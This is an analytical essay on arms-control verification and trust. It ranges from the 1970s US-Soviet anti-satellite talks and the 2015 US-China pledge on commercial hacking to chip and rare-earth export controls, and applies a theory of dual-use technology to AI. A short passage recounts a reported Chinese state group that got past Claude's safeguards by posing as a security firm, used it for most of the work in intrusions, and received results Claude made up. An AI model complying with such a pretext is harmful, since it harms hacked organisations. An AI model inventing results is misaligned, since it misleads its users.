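The United States and the Soviet Union both relied on satellites to count each other's missiles. In the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, they promised not to interfere with these satellites, but neither gave up the means to attack them. The United States had operated nuclear-armed interceptors on Pacific islands in the 1960s. The Soviet Union tested an interceptor from 1968 to 1971 and resumed testing in 1976. In March 1977 President Jimmy Carter announced he had suggested to Moscow that both countries forgo such weapons. That October his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the matter would significantly affect ratification of a new SALT agreement, according to Shulman's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1977).

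*ASAT Arms Control* (1985), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives the history of the talks on anti-satellite (ASAT) weapons. The delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern in early 1979, and in Vienna from April to June 1979.

The Space Shuttle, a reusable American spacecraft that had not yet flown, was an obstacle in the talks. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, cites American diplomatic records showing that Soviet negotiators frequently asked to put it on the list of banned weapons. The Americans considered it a civilian vehicle and refused. They said they would never use it against satellites but struggled to think of a way for Moscow to check this. They also worried that the Soviets could hide weapons on ordinary satellites.

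By the spring of 1979 the delegations were discussing a narrower promise not to damage, destroy or change the trajectory of each other's satellites. The Soviet side wanted an exception for satellites that committed "hostile acts". The American chief negotiator, Robert Buchheim, reported the argument on 4 May in his *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria* (1979). His Soviet counterpart, Khlestov, pointed out that the treaty would ban every effective way of stopping a satellite, so a state threatened by one would have no legal defence. Withdrawing from the treaty would take weeks or months, but the danger might last minutes. Buchheim thought consultation would be enough and found it hard to take seriously such a sudden threat, which he likened to a monster that could eat all of Cleveland in one bite.

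Vance raised the issue with Dobrynin on 17 May. According to his talking points, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, the delegations had begun a joint draft and were getting closer on which space objects it would cover. Vance thought "hostile acts" might be the hardest issue left. Under the Soviet wording, either side could destroy a satellite simply by claiming to be the target of a hostile act, which he said would make the agreement hollow.

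This record complicates Vaynman and Volpe's explanation that disputes over telling peaceful craft from weapons had stalled the talks well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The State Department's *Preface* to its published documents also blames the Shuttle dispute and the problem of defining an anti-satellite capability. But Hafner, in *Anti-Satellite Weapons*, judged that the two countries had made important progress towards common positions and that prospects remained good. The quarrel over hostile acts was partly a dual-use problem, because it concerned what a satellite might be for. It was also about who would decide that a satellite had been used for a hostile act, which would have been in dispute even if every satellite's purpose had been clear.

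The two programmes were also unequal. American officials regarded the Soviet interceptor as operational, while their own more advanced weapon was untested, so a permanent test ban could have left the United States behind. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* shows that American officials had agreed on a framework that would ban tests in space. But Defence Secretary Harold Brown wanted to keep the option of such tests, because he doubted that the United States could be confident in a weapon it had never fired at a target in space. Brzezinski passed this view on to Carter as a most significant point in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. According to the CIA's *ASAT Arms Control Paper*, the Soviet delegation at Helsinki seemed open to a deal on non-interference but would not discuss a comprehensive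 ban or a ban on testing in space.

The Vienna round of talks on satellite weapons ended on 15 June 1979. Each delegation had agreed to tell the other when it was ready to resume. Three days later Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II, which limited long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and neither side ever told the other it was ready to resume the satellite talks.

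### The 1984 report to Congress

Moscow returned to the subject in August 1981 with a draft treaty against putting weapons in orbit. The draft mentioned "piloted space vessels of multiple use", which meant craft like the Shuttle. The Shuttle *Columbia* had made its first flight that April, and Stearman (1981), in *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, told Ronald Reagan's national security adviser that its performance might have prompted the proposal. A second draft, in 1983, would also have banned all anti-satellite tests, required both countries to destroy their anti-satellite weapons, and barred crewed spacecraft from any military use. The United States could hardly accept the last clause, because it planned to launch its reconnaissance satellites from the Shuttle. Reagan's administration declined to negotiate on either draft.

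Congress withheld money for the American weapon until Reagan explained his policy, which he did in a report sent on 31 March 1984. In it, his officials argued that some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites, which made it "impossible to verify compliance" with a comprehensive ban. Inspections might in principle have shown what a given spacecraft was for, but the officials thought that allowing Soviet ones would create "an unacceptable risk", because satellites had become part of so much in the armed forces and the economy.

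American officials also had a motive to find a ban unworkable. *ASAT Arms Control* records that they wanted an American anti-satellite weapon, partly to threaten the Soviet satellites that could find targets for Soviet forces. Even a perfect method of inspection might not have changed their minds. Still, inspection remained a problem after the report. In January 1985, as Washington prepared for new arms talks in Geneva, American officials were again stressing on-site inspection for any ban on satellite weapons, but they were still unwilling to accept its security risks. The last attempt failed between 1987 and 1989.

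The same governments signed SALT II in 1979, the INF Treaty in 1987 and another missile treaty, START, in 1991, and the last two provided for elaborate inspections. General distrust therefore cannot explain why the talks on satellite weapons failed, because it was also present in the missile talks. But the comparison does not show that dual use was the cause, because the balance of forces also differed. Both sides had large missile forces by the 1970s, whereas only one had a working satellite interceptor of the kind then current. There is good evidence that dual use ruled out a comprehensive ban, but much weaker evidence that it ruled out the narrower promise Vance thought was within reach in May 1979.

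### Detection and disclosure

Vaynman and Volpe built a general theory around the difficulty Reagan's officials described. A government that signs an arms agreement needs enough information to catch cheating, which they call detection. But it does not want its rival to learn about everything else it owns, which they call disclosure. How badly these aims conflict depends on two properties of the technology.

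Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by what the object looks like, whether the military and civilian versions share a development path, whether states deploy them differently, and how fast one can turn into the other. Rockets show why it matters. In 1964 the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements followed. Better satellites also helped, but American analysts in a 1971 estimate credited the visible differences between the rockets and between their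 launch sites.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It rises with the number of uses and falls as the cost of each unit rises. When a technology is widely used, an inspector checking one item also sees much that the agreement does not cover, such as the workings of other weapons, equipment stored nearby, factories that would be targets in a war, and trade secrets.

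Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is not very integrated with the rest of a country's military. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so states need inspectors, but the inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials complained that Moscow might use international inspections for industrial espionage on nuclear technology. They named no wider military risk, and they saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

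Vaynman and Volpe do not use Kydd's formula, but it can put numbers on the trade-off. With the earlier payoffs and no inspection, the trust threshold was 0.67. Suppose that inspectors catch cheating early enough to raise the payoff for being exploited from 0 to 1. Suppose also that a state which cooperates, and so lets the inspectors in, gives away secrets worth d. Its payoff for mutual cooperation falls to 4−d and its payoff for being exploited to 1−d, so the threshold becomes

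(1+d) / 2

If the inspectors learn nothing beyond what they came for, d is zero and the threshold falls to 0.5. When d reaches one third, the threshold is back at 0.67 and the inspections no longer help. At d = 1 the threshold reaches 1, so even a state certain of its rival's good faith would gain nothing by cooperating. Distinguishability determines whether a state needs inspectors, because it can detect cheating on easily recognised weapons with its own satellites and spies, which keeps d at zero. When a state does need inspectors, integration determines how large d is.

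### Twenty-four technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology they could identify as a distinct weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, 24 in all. Five changed character over time, which made 29 episodes. They rated each episode for distinguishability and integration, then looked at what governments had negotiated.

| Technology | Episodes | Examples | What governments did |
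|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970 | Reached agreements, some without inspectors |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Accepted intrusive inspections or banned only a narrow activity, and sometimes agreed on nothing |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Mostly reached agreements and relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
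| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, space technology since 1970, drones since 2006 | Reached one agreement, without verification |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone", where governments need intrusive inspections to catch cheating but find them too dangerous to allow.

The evidence for the dead zone comes from fewer cases than the number of episodes suggests. One of its five entries is motor vehicles since 1885, which Vaynman and Volpe count as strong support because no agreement exists. But they list no attempt to negotiate one, and they score early firearms and hypersonic vehicles as neutral even though those have no agreements either. The other four entries are cyber weapons, drones and space technology, where governments considered limits but failed to agree on them, and biological technology, where they signed a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe also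 say that they are isolating the effect of technology and that politics matters too.

Space technology, biological technology and drones all moved into the dead zone as they became cheaper, more capable or more widely used. So far, none of the five technologies in the zone has moved out.

The one treaty in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and its history gives little reason to sign a treaty without inspections. Biological weapons had few military uses, but the industry that could make them was spread through the civilian economy, and a laboratory growing a lethal agent may look like any other. The signatories banned the weapons but created no system of verification. In 1980 American officials learned of an anthrax outbreak the year before at a biological weapons factory in Sverdlovsk that the Soviets were running in violation of the treaty. The discovery harmed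 the separate talks on chemical weapons and further soured relations with Moscow.

Vaynman and Volpe rate the convention as moderate support for their theory, since governments reached an agreement but could not check compliance. Kydd's model suggests a harsher assessment of the convention. A state that means to cheat loses nothing by signing a treaty without inspectors, so its signature is no evidence of good faith. Such a treaty can therefore hardly increase trust, but it can reduce it, because a discovered violation is strong evidence of bad faith.

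### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to land in the dead zone. They think military AI systems will probably look the same as civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose buried in the code, so inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings. But the armed forces and the economy will both use AI so widely that governments will fear what such access might reveal about other weapons or products. Vaynman and Volpe call the resulting obstacles to international control insurmountable, even once governments have a clearer idea of what AI can do.

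This forecast applies their theory and is not a finding from their data. Their 24 technologies do not include AI. They left out anything that only improves other weapons, such as electricity, and in their conclusion they describe AI as this kind of enabling technology. Most of the technologies they left out were widely used and free of treaty limits, and their military uses were hard to distinguish from civilian ones, so including them would have seemed to strengthen the case. They excluded these technologies because states had little to gain from limiting them. States may have more to gain from limiting AI than electricity if the American and Chinese governments come to fear the same dangers from AI.

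Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applies the framework to foundation models, which are trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. Hickey, who was working at OpenAI, agrees that these models are highly integrated and that their military and civilian uses tend to be hard to distinguish. A model that helps doctors make diagnoses could sort casualties on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence. The more general a model is, the easier it is to convert to military use. But Hickey thinks that distinguishability varies across a model's inputs, its capabilities, the systems built on it, and its deployment. A system built into military hardware after special research and testing may be fairly easy to recognise, even if the model underneath it is not.

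If AI is in the dead zone, a refusal to be inspected is weak evidence of a government's intentions. Gorbachev's decision to admit inspectors in 1987 was good evidence of his intentions, but even peaceful governments in Beijing and Washington would refuse to let each other examine their companies' models. Each would be wrong to treat the other's refusal as a sign of hostility, just as Moscow would have been wrong to conclude from the American position on the Shuttle that Washington planned to attack Soviet satellites.

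### Data centres and rules of conduct

An agreement might not need to cover all of AI. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed civilian nuclear power but required inspections to check that its fuel was not used in bombs. In AI, the best candidate for similar treatment is compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Hickey calls compute more promising than data or algorithms for telling civilian from military use. Large data centres are also fixed in place, so a rival can find them far more easily than copied files.

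Finding a data centre does not reveal what its owners use it for. Hickey gives the example of processors that can both model the climate and simulate a military campaign. Inspectors would have to go inside or find another way to check how the centre is used, which raises the question of how much else they would learn.

Chemical weapons may be a better guide to AI than nuclear weapons. Armies made little use of them, but industry used the underlying chemistry widely. When governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, but the governments still agreed to an intrusive system. Data centres that mostly serve businesses could perhaps accept similar inspections. The comparison fails if armed forces use the same buildings, because an inspector checking a company's training run would then be close to military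 work. Hickey cites tests of two commercial AI systems, Donovan and Palantir's AIP, for battlefield planning, so commercial and military AI may already be hard to separate.

Governments could try to separate military AI from civilian AI. The Soviet Union did something similar, for its own reasons, when it moved its missiles into silos. If both armed forces ran their AI at isolated sites, the civilian sites would be safer to open to inspection. But each military would lose some of the benefit of commercial technology, and neither side would want to accept that loss alone. The isolated sites would also stay closed, and a suspicious rival would worry about those most.

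Vaynman and Volpe suggest a different way around the dead zone: regulating how states use a technology rather than whether they possess it. Outsiders can often see an attack even when they could not have seen the preparations. The drawback, as they admit, is that the victim can respond only after the damage. Buchheim and Khlestov were negotiating a promise of this kind in 1979, and it ran into trouble over its exceptions. If the United States and China promised not to use AI to disable each other's power grids, each would probably want the right to strike back if the other broke the promise, and the other would have Vance's reason for refusing to put that right in the text.

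## The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking and the promises of a rising power

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced at the White House that neither the US nor the Chinese government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Vaynman and Volpe recommend this kind of promise, which restricts what governments do with a technology but lets them keep it. Both governments kept their hackers under the agreement. It is one of the few digital promises between the two countries that are old enough to judge by their outcome.

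### What the two presidents promised

Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" theft by hacking. The ban covered only hacking done "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (quoted in Conventus Law, 2015), so it did not apply to ordinary espionage. China would not break its promise by stealing the plans of an American transport aircraft for its air force, but it would by stealing the same files for a Chinese airliner manufacturer. Whether a theft broke the agreement therefore depended on what a government knew and intended, which could not be determined from the victim's network.

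The remaining terms were procedural. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, each side would respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity, and senior officials would meet twice a year to review the responses. The White House text, which Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* reproduces, made help with investigations subject to each country's own laws. Neither side accepted inspections or agreed to penalties for violations.

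The promise required neither government to give up anything it admitted doing. Obama said at the press conference that the United States did not spy for commercial gain, and Chinese officials had long denied that China did. Like a signature on the Biological Weapons Convention, the pledge was therefore no evidence of good faith. Obama took much the same view, saying that the question now is whether words are "followed by actions" (USC US-China Institute, *Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, Joint Press Conference, September 25, 2015*, 2015).

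### The threat behind the pledge

Washington had spent sixteen months increasing pressure on China over hacking. In May 2014 prosecutors indicted five officers of China's People's Liberation Army, the first time the United States had charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on foreign hackers. On 31 August Fortune (2015) reported, citing the Washington Post, that his officials were debating sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals. About a week before Xi arrived, Obama told business leaders that he was preparing measures that would put significant strain on relations. *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all* (Hackett, 2015) then reported on 16 September that the administration seemed to have decided against acting before the visit.

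The threat gave Beijing a reason to comply but made its compliance harder to interpret. In the earlier example, a signal that a hostile state would send only one time in five raised an observer's belief that the state was not hostile from 0.3 to 0.68. If the threat of sanctions made a hostile government stop stealing nine times in ten, seeing the theft stop should raise that belief only to 0.32. When a threat is strong enough to make any government comply, Washington learns almost nothing from compliance about whether Beijing is hostile.

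Threatening sanctions can still be worthwhile, because American companies benefit when theft falls, whatever China's motive for reducing it. But Washington would have to maintain the threat for as long as it wanted theft to stay down.

### Fewer break-ins, and four ways to explain them

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) gave a detailed public count of Chinese intrusions nine months later. FireEye, an American security firm, had followed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It identified 262 successful break-ins in records going back to early 2013, 182 of them at American organisations. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) gives FireEye's headline figure, a 90 per cent fall in breaches by China-based groups over two years.

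The timing of the decline does not fit the agreement well. FireEye dated its start to mid-2014, soon after the indictments and more than a year before the Rose Garden announcement. A steeper fall came in the summer of 2015, which FireEye thought might have been deliberate, to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. The decline may have had more than one cause.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
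|---|---|---|
| Beijing curbed commercial theft | FireEye no longer saw data theft at the old volume, and the sharpest fall came just before the agreement | The decline began a year earlier, and 13 groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge |
| Hackers hid better | One group replaced tools that a report had exposed, and some of the new ones evaded detection | Another group kept the same tools for two years, and security firms saw more Chinese hacking in Russia and elsewhere |
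| China reorganised its hackers | Xi was centralising military hacking and cracking down on officials who used state resources for themselves | The army's new cyber branch dates only from 31 December 2015, and FireEye saw no coordinated change across the groups |
| Hackers moved to permitted targets | Two American companies hacked in 2016 had government contracts, and spying on foreign governments and armies rose | Groups also broke into a healthcare organisation and several semiconductor firms |

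Concealment matters most for trust, because it lets a hostile government produce the same figures as an honest one. Suppose a hostile government would stop one time in five, and would successfully hide its theft half the times it did not stop. Detected breaches would then fall six times in ten under a hostile government, and an observer who started with a 0.3 probability that the government was honest should raise it only to 0.42. The increase in Chinese hacking elsewhere is decent evidence that the hackers had not become undetectable in general, though they may have taken more care in American networks. Fortune (2016) raised the possibility of better concealment as soon as the figures came out. Laura Galante, a FireEye analyst, told the magazine that it was hard to know whether intruders worked for the state or had economic motives.

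Better detection would have solved only part of this problem. Between August 2015 and March 2016, one group gathered files on navigation software inside an American technology company. Such software can guide a delivery van or a missile, and FireEye admitted that it could not firmly classify such espionage without seeing how the thieves used the data. In the satellite talks of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on what a spacecraft was for. The stolen files also had two possible uses, and only people in China knew which one was intended.

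FireEye also doubted that the groups, which included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, all answered to Beijing in the same way. A contractor who kept stealing after September 2015 might have been following orders or ignoring orders to stop. In June 2016 a senior Obama administration official told Reuters that the government was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying.

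### What American officials concluded later

In November 2017 federal prosecutors charged three Chinese men with hacking several companies. They said one of the men had stolen trade secrets from Trimble, an American maker of navigation equipment, in January 2016, less than four months after the pledge. But the prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the theft, so the case did not establish whether Beijing had knowingly supported it.

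The US Trade Representative went further in March 2018 and concluded that the Chinese government was still hacking American companies to take their secrets. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, but that attacks had dropped dramatically after 2015. In December the Justice Department charged two men whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. It said they belonged to a group that had broken into firms that run other companies' computer networks. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the hacking violated China's commitment.

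The Trade Representative's finding deserves some caution because the Trump administration was looking for grounds to impose tariffs, and the finding supplied the legal basis for them. Joyce's account is more persuasive because he conceded that the hacking had dropped. Together with the indictments, his account suggests a real but partial lull followed by renewed theft, with civilian intelligence doing work that the army had once done. This evidence does not show what Xi intended in 2015. He may have planned to resume the theft all along, or he may have stopped caring about the pledge once a trade war had made good relations with Washington unlikely.

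Xi also said in the Rose Garden that China did not intend to militarise the islands it was building in the South China Sea, a statement that outsiders could check much more easily than the hacking pledge. By the end of 2016 satellite photographs showed guns on the islands, and in 2018 American officials reported missiles. Beijing called the weapons defensive. Washington knew about the guns fairly quickly but argued for years about the trade secrets, and knowing did not restore the promised behaviour in either case.

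### Companies as monitors

During the Cold War each superpower checked the other's missiles with its own satellites and kept most of the pictures secret, whereas companies supplied much of the public evidence on Chinese hacking. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, traced years of theft to a single Chinese army unit. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Weedon (2015) said that FireEye served 3,100 customers in 67 countries. A government can cite such a firm in public without exposing its own spies. But FireEye saw mainly what happened to its customers, and it had a commercial interest in what it reported. Reporting a fall in hacking is bad for business at a firm that sells protection from it, so FireEye's 90 per cent figure is easier to believe. A warning from FireEye that hacking had got worse would deserve more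 suspicion.

AI companies can now detect hackers who use their models. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported on GTG-1002, its name for a group that it judged with high confidence to be working for the Chinese state. Anthropic had noticed in mid-September that the group was using Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators got round Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from finding weak points to sorting stolen data, and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. A handful of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also invented some results, including passwords that did not work. Anthropic closed the accounts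 and informed the victims and the authorities.

FireEye had to reconstruct an attack from the traces it left in a victim's network, but Anthropic could read the instructions that the attackers had typed into Anthropic's own service. Arms inspectors never had such a direct view. Hackers can avoid this scrutiny, however, by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own machines.

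Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's account. Security researchers criticised the company for publishing none of the technical traces that let other firms look for the same intruders. It also gave little evidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said that he was not familiar with the report and that China opposed hacking. In 2013 an earlier spokesperson had called Mandiant's accusation "both irresponsible and unprofessional". Beijing also had reason to distrust Anthropic, which had lobbied for tighter limits on chip sales to China. Even if Anthropic was right on every point, it did not show that China had broken the 2015 pledge. Spying on a chemical manufacturer breaks the pledge only if the purpose is commercial, and Anthropic could not necessarily tell from the hackers' instructions who would use the data.

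In 2020, the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 accused the CIA of hacking Chinese industries for eleven years. Neither government treats the other's companies as neutral. This is a serious weakness in them as monitors, because an agreement needs someone who can clear a suspected cheat as well as accuse one. AI companies, which also make their own commitments, are in an even more awkward position than FireEye was, because they compete directly with the industry they would be reporting on.

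### Why a rising state's good conduct is hard to read

Even if Washington had counted every break-in, it would still have been unsure what China would do later, because China was growing stronger. The Soviet Union was declining in 1988, so a broken Soviet promise would have hurt Washington less the later it came.

Brandon Yoder, who ran the laboratory test of Kydd's model with Haynes, argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) that a rising state with hostile aims has strong reasons to cooperate while stronger states can still punish it. Cooperating brings it trade and time, and lets it make its demands later from a stronger position. A rising state with friendly aims also cooperates, so other states can learn little about a rising state's aims from its cooperation. Yoder writes that China mostly worked within American-led institutions in the early 2000s, but some American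 observers pointed out that even a hostile China would have done so.

The earlier payoffs show how growth undermines reassurance. At p=0.3, opening stakes between 0.35 and 0.55 of the main ones revealed which type a state was. But if a hostile state expects to be so much stronger by the main round that exploiting its rival will bring 6 instead of 4, it gains more by waiting and will bluff at any opening stake below 0.71. The trustworthy state still cannot risk stakes above 0.55, so no opening stake separates the two types.

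Growth also makes hostile-looking behaviour harder to interpret. Yoder lists four possible motives for China's push into the South China Sea, which are natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping, and national identity. Only some of these threaten important US interests. In the late nineteenth century the United States, then the rising power, quarrelled repeatedly with Britain over the Western Hemisphere, but the two countries got on well once those disputes had been settled in America's favour. Yoder (2020), in *How credible are China's foreign policy signals?*, concluded that both optimists and pessimists about China had read too much into its behaviour.

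It is less clear which country is rising in AI. If American companies pulled further ahead, Beijing would have the same reason to discount an American promise of restraint as Washington had for discounting Xi's 2015 promise.

### Hedging as a partial remedy

Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, used a formal model to argue that a declining state can make its rival's cooperation more credible by adopting limited containment, a policy of moderate opposition well short of war. A hostile rising state pretends to be friendly because it hopes to avoid opposition altogether. If it expects some opposition however well it behaves, it has less to gain from pretending, so a rising state's cooperation becomes better evidence of friendly aims. In Yoder's model, this evidence is good enough to keep the declining state from starting a preventive war, even when that state expects to lose a great deal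 of power.

In the example above, suppose hedging reduced the hostile state's expected payoff for later exploitation from 6 to 4.5. It would then bluff only when the opening stakes were below 0.44, so cooperation at stakes between 0.44 and 0.55 would again distinguish a friendly state from a hostile one. Hedging would also hurt a friendly state, but its choice would stay the same if it were hurt equally whether or not it cooperated.

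In 2015, Obama threatened sanctions if the hacking continued and held them back when Xi signed the agreement, so even a hostile government had good reason to look compliant. Under Yoder's hedging policy, Washington would have kept some restrictions in place whatever Xi signed, which would have reduced its power to reward him. A government should therefore make some of its pressure permanent if it wants to learn its rival's intentions, but keep the pressure conditional if its priority is reducing theft this year.

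Hedging has drawbacks that the model makes easy to underrate. Yoder accepts that two friendly states end up competing a little, but leaders in the rising state may not believe that the containment is limited. If they conclude that Washington means to hold their country down permanently, even a friendly rising state may stop cooperating, which removes the evidence that it is friendly. In a later, more guarded article, Yoder describes signals under shifting power as only partially credible and allows that declining states will only sometimes be willing to hedge.

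### Whether Americans respond to conduct or words

Yoder's argument is about what observers ought to conclude, but Powers and Strange (2025), in *Can rising powers reassure?*, tested what Americans actually conclude. In 2021 they surveyed 813 people working at foreign policy think tanks and advocacy organisations and 551 volunteers from the general public. Everyone read about an unnamed country that was not a democracy, had grown fast for years and would be much more powerful in 25 years.

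Powers and Strange varied the story at random. In half the versions, the country's foreign aid followed international good practice. It coordinated with other donors, hired local workers and published where the money went. In the other half, it did the reverse and mostly helped local elites. Separately, its leaders either said they were satisfied with their influence in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund or demanded more. The effect sizes below, from Powers and Strange's 2023 working paper, are percentage-point increases in the share of people who called the country a threat to American national security.

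| Change in the story | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Aid breaks good practice instead of following it | 26.7 | 16.9 |
| Leaders sound dissatisfied instead of satisfied | about 7 | 9.2 |
| The same change in words, where aid follows good practice | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| The same change in words, where aid breaks it | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |

Conduct mattered more than words to both experts and the public, and words helped only a country that was already behaving well. Good conduct also made experts 24 points more willing, and the public 15 points more willing, to give the country a bigger say in international economic institutions. Statements that the country was satisfied made no detectable difference to that willingness. Kydd would broadly predict this, since a hostile state loses little by making a speech.

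The experts' reaction is harder to reconcile with Yoder's argument. They read that the country would be much stronger in 25 years, which by that argument should have led them to discount its present good behaviour, but the behaviour still reassured them. They may have been naive, or they may reasonably have thought that a country that runs honest aid programmes is less likely to be hostile. Powers and Strange did not include a country whose power was steady, so we can't tell from their results whether the prospect of growth made the experts more cautious.

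Respondents also learned from the story how the country behaved, an advantage Obama's officials lacked in 2016. Before Xi's conduct on hacking could reassure anyone, those officials had to decide whether fewer detected break-ins meant less theft.

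## Chip and rare-earth controls between trading partners

Companies and customs offices record most shipments of chips and minerals, so Washington and Beijing can see far more of each other's trade policy than of each other's hacking. Motives are harder to judge, because a government may allow a sale to reassure a rival, please an industry or gain leverage over the buyer. Washington and Moscow seldom faced this problem because they traded so little.

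In the summer of 1972, after a bad harvest, the Soviet Union bought about a quarter of the American wheat crop at prices that Washington subsidised. That October the two governments signed an agreement that promised Soviet goods normal American tariff rates. Congress then added the Jackson–Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974, denying normal tariffs and government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration. Moscow called this interference in its internal affairs and abandoned the agreement in January 1975. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union, which the amendment's sponsors wanted to increase, fell by more than half between 1973 and 1975.

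Trade still grew, mostly because the Soviet Union kept buying grain, and reached about $4.5 billion in 1979, the most in any year of détente. That was roughly 1 per cent of American foreign trade. US–China goods trade came to about $415 billion in 2025, even though a tariff war had cut it by more than a quarter in a year. Adjusted for inflation, that is about twenty times the Soviet figure.

Détente included some trade in technology. Brookings' *What the Cold War can teach Washington about Chinese tech tensions* describes a 1969 reform of American export law that encouraged sales of computers and advanced machinery to the Soviet bloc, in the hope that trade would improve relations. By 1982 Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger was calling such technology the "rope to hang us" and complaining that American ball-bearing machines had made Soviet missiles more accurate. Nixon's officials and Weinberger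 disagreed about whether selling technology to a rival improves relations or strengthens its military, and Americans now have the same disagreement over AI chips.

### Controls on chips and minerals

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules* calls this the biggest change in decades to American policy on technology exports to China. A year later the United States tightened the rules because Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, had been designing products that fell just below the limits.

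China responded to US chip controls by restricting mineral exports. It accounts for 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also dominates the refining of rare earths, a group of metals needed for the strong magnets in electric motors and guided missiles. Each government justified its own controls on national security grounds and attributed the other's to less flattering motives.

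| Date | Step | Stated purpose | The other side's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Keep China from using them for military AI | An abuse of export controls to hold back Chinese industry |
| December 2024 | Beijing bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Security and non-proliferation, since the minerals have military uses | Retaliation for wider chip controls |
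| April 2025 | Beijing requires export licences for seven rare earths | The same | Retaliation for Trump's new tariffs |
| October 2025 | Beijing widens the controls, including to some foreign goods with Chinese rare earths in them | The same | A bid for power over the world's supply chains |

The readings in the last column are probably right about timing. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that the December 2024 ban followed an expansion of American chip controls, and that the first rare-earth controls followed Trump's tariffs. But retaliation and security are compatible motives. A government that feared a conflict would want to withhold materials for its rival's missiles, and would do so when it had something to retaliate for.

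In April 2025 Washington also stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits. Officials cited the risk that Chinese supercomputers would use it. The administration reversed itself three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the reversal was part of a bargain over rare-earth magnets and that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Within weeks China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 contained a hidden means of controlling it from abroad. Nvidia said it did not.

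The reversal undermined the security argument for the original ban. Any danger the H20 posed to the United States in April would still have existed in July, because a supply of magnets did nothing to reduce it. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude either that Washington had exaggerated the danger or that it would sell dangerous things in exchange for something it wanted. Yoder advised governments that want to learn a rival's intentions to keep part of their pressure constant. Washington instead made a security control conditional by trading it for magnets.

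Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China paused its October rare-earth controls for a year and suspended the minerals ban. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. China kept its general licensing system, and American military users still could not buy the minerals.

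### What a licensed sale reveals

Trump went further after the Busan meeting, saying in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms the Commerce Department set in January 2026. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

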